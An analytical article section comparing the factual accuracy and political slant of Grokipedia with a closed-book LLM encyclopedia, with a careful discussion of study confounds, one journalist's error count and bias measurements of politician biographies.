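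### Grokipedia against a closed-book encyclopedia

Saeed and Razniewski compared Grokipedia with LLMpedia on 1,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia subjects. GPT-5-mini wrote the LLMpedia articles from memory, and the researchers downloaded the Grokipedia articles on 24 February 2026. They checked up to ten claims from each article, as in their main audit, but against both Wikipedia and the selected web pages.

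| | LLMpedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by Wikipedia | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| Refuted by Wikipedia | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Unverifiable from Wikipedia | 13.3% | 19.1% |
| Supported by web pages | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| Refuted by web pages | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Average length in words | 2,016 | 7,376 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia's wording | 0.256 | 0.493 |

The similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and compares the words in two texts, with more weight on rare words. Grokipedia's wording was much closer to Wikipedia's, yet Wikipedia supported a smaller share of Grokipedia's claims. Saeed and Razniewski use the term "retrieval trap" for the way a text can resemble a good source without being as accurate.

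For several reasons, the comparison doesn't establish that a model is more accurate when it writes from memory.

Grokipedia's articles were 3.7 times as long as LLMpedia's. They were also longer than the Wikipedia articles used to check them, which averaged 4,105 words, so they must contain material that Wikipedia can't confirm. LLMpedia's articles were half as long as Wikipedia's and could keep to the best-known facts. Checking ten claims per article also covers less of a longer article, with one claim checked for every 740 words of Grokipedia and one for every 200 words of LLMpedia.

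The number of supported and refuted claims in an article also depends on its length. If both encyclopedias made the same number of claims per word and the sampled rates held throughout, a Grokipedia article would contain about 3.4 times as many supported claims as an LLMpedia article, but about eight times as many refuted ones.

Testing the most-edited subjects probably lowered Grokipedia's score. In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) found that soon after its launch, Grokipedia was more likely to have rewritten pages, rather than copied them, if they had many references, recent edits and disputes between editors. The test therefore probably included a smaller share of copied articles than Grokipedia as a whole, and copied articles would score almost perfectly against Wikipedia.

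Using Wikipedia as the reference should help both Grokipedia, which copied from it, and LLMpedia, because GPT-5-mini almost certainly learned from the same articles. The web pages are a more independent check, and against them the gap in supported claims shrinks from 6.9 points to 2.9. The margin of error for the 2.9-point gap is almost three points, judging by the published spread between articles. The difference in refuted claims is more robust, at one point with either kind of evidence.

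Saeed and Razniewski built one of the two encyclopedias they compared. Their human check of the judge did not cover Grokipedia's longer and wordier text, so a one-point difference in refuted claims could come from the judge.

Finally, the two encyclopedias come from different models with different instructions, so a fair test would have one model write about the same subjects at the same length, with and without sources. In *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with short questions. Five models built small knowledge graphs from memory and answered from them, either directly or after correcting the graphs with Wikipedia and Google. On SimpleQA, the corrections raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 24.9% to 43.3% and Llama 4 Scout's from 14.1% to 37.1%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 25.3% to 23.5%. Outside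 sources therefore usually help, and Grokipedia's lower score is more likely due to how it chose and used sources than to a general disadvantage of retrieval.

#### One subject checks his own article

Adair, who founded PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University, published his check of Grokipedia on 2 November 2026. Its 5,600-word article about him was labelled "fact-checked by Grok", but he found 32 errors in it. Only seven seemed to be pure inventions. Wikipedia's article on him had 700 words and no errors, though he thought it highlighted trivial events and neglected larger ones.

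This is one article, and Adair knows things about his life that no judge could find in a reference. But it shows how easily a sample of ten claims can miss an article's errors. If the article has as many facts per word as the ChatGPT biographies in the FActScore study, it contains about 1,260 facts, and 32 errors would be 2.5% of them. About three in four random samples of ten claims would then contain none of the errors.

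A second Grokipedia article, titled "Bill Adair", merges him with a baseball player and manager of the same name who died in 2002. According to the article, he spent 19 years in minor league baseball, then founded PolitiFact and won a Pulitzer Prize. This is the same error as in the Michael Jordan example, and checking each claim separately can miss it.

### Slant in accurate text

Checking claims also misses slant. In 2019, Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law that banned most abortions once a doctor can detect cardiac activity in the embryo. Wikipedia's sentence only reports the signing, but Grokipedia's begins, "A longstanding pro-life advocate". Both sentences could pass a factual check. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, gave them to a program that estimates the probability that an author supports conservatives. It was almost 0 for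 Wikipedia's sentence and almost 1 for Grokipedia's.

They used the program to compare the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,162 US politicians on 11–12 February 2026 and 1,614 on 8 November. A biography's lean is the average probability that its author supports conservatives minus the average probability that its author supports liberals. In February, 89% of Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by an average of 0.126. Democrats' biographies had almost the same lean on both, on average. The November results were almost the same for these politicians.

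For 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, the researchers compared the lean with a score based on voting records, which is negative for liberals and positive for conservatives:

Shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

The formula shifts a conservative with a score of 0.5 right by 0.18 and a liberal with a score of −0.5 left by about 0.05. The shift is zero at around −0.3, which helps explain why the average Democrat barely moves. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum instead of favouring a party. Their conclusion fits the slope, but the formula also shifts a politician at the exact centre right by 0.067.

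The program can't distinguish an author taking a side from one describing a politician's positions, and a longer biography may simply describe more positions. But the pattern also held in the third of pairs that were closest in length, so length alone doesn't explain it.

Vlahos and colleagues measured slant in another way, by asking four language models to rate whole articles on members of governments around the world. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased for or against their subjects, compared with 30% of Wikipedia's. These percentages depend heavily on the judge, since across both encyclopedias DeepSeek rated 87% of articles neutral and Claude only 25%. But all four models, including Grok, which had written Grokipedia, rated it as more biased than Wikipedia. They also rated Wikipedia as biased, with more favourable coverage of socially liberal politicians, so an evaluator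 who treats Wikipedia as neutral measures only the difference in slant between the two encyclopedias.
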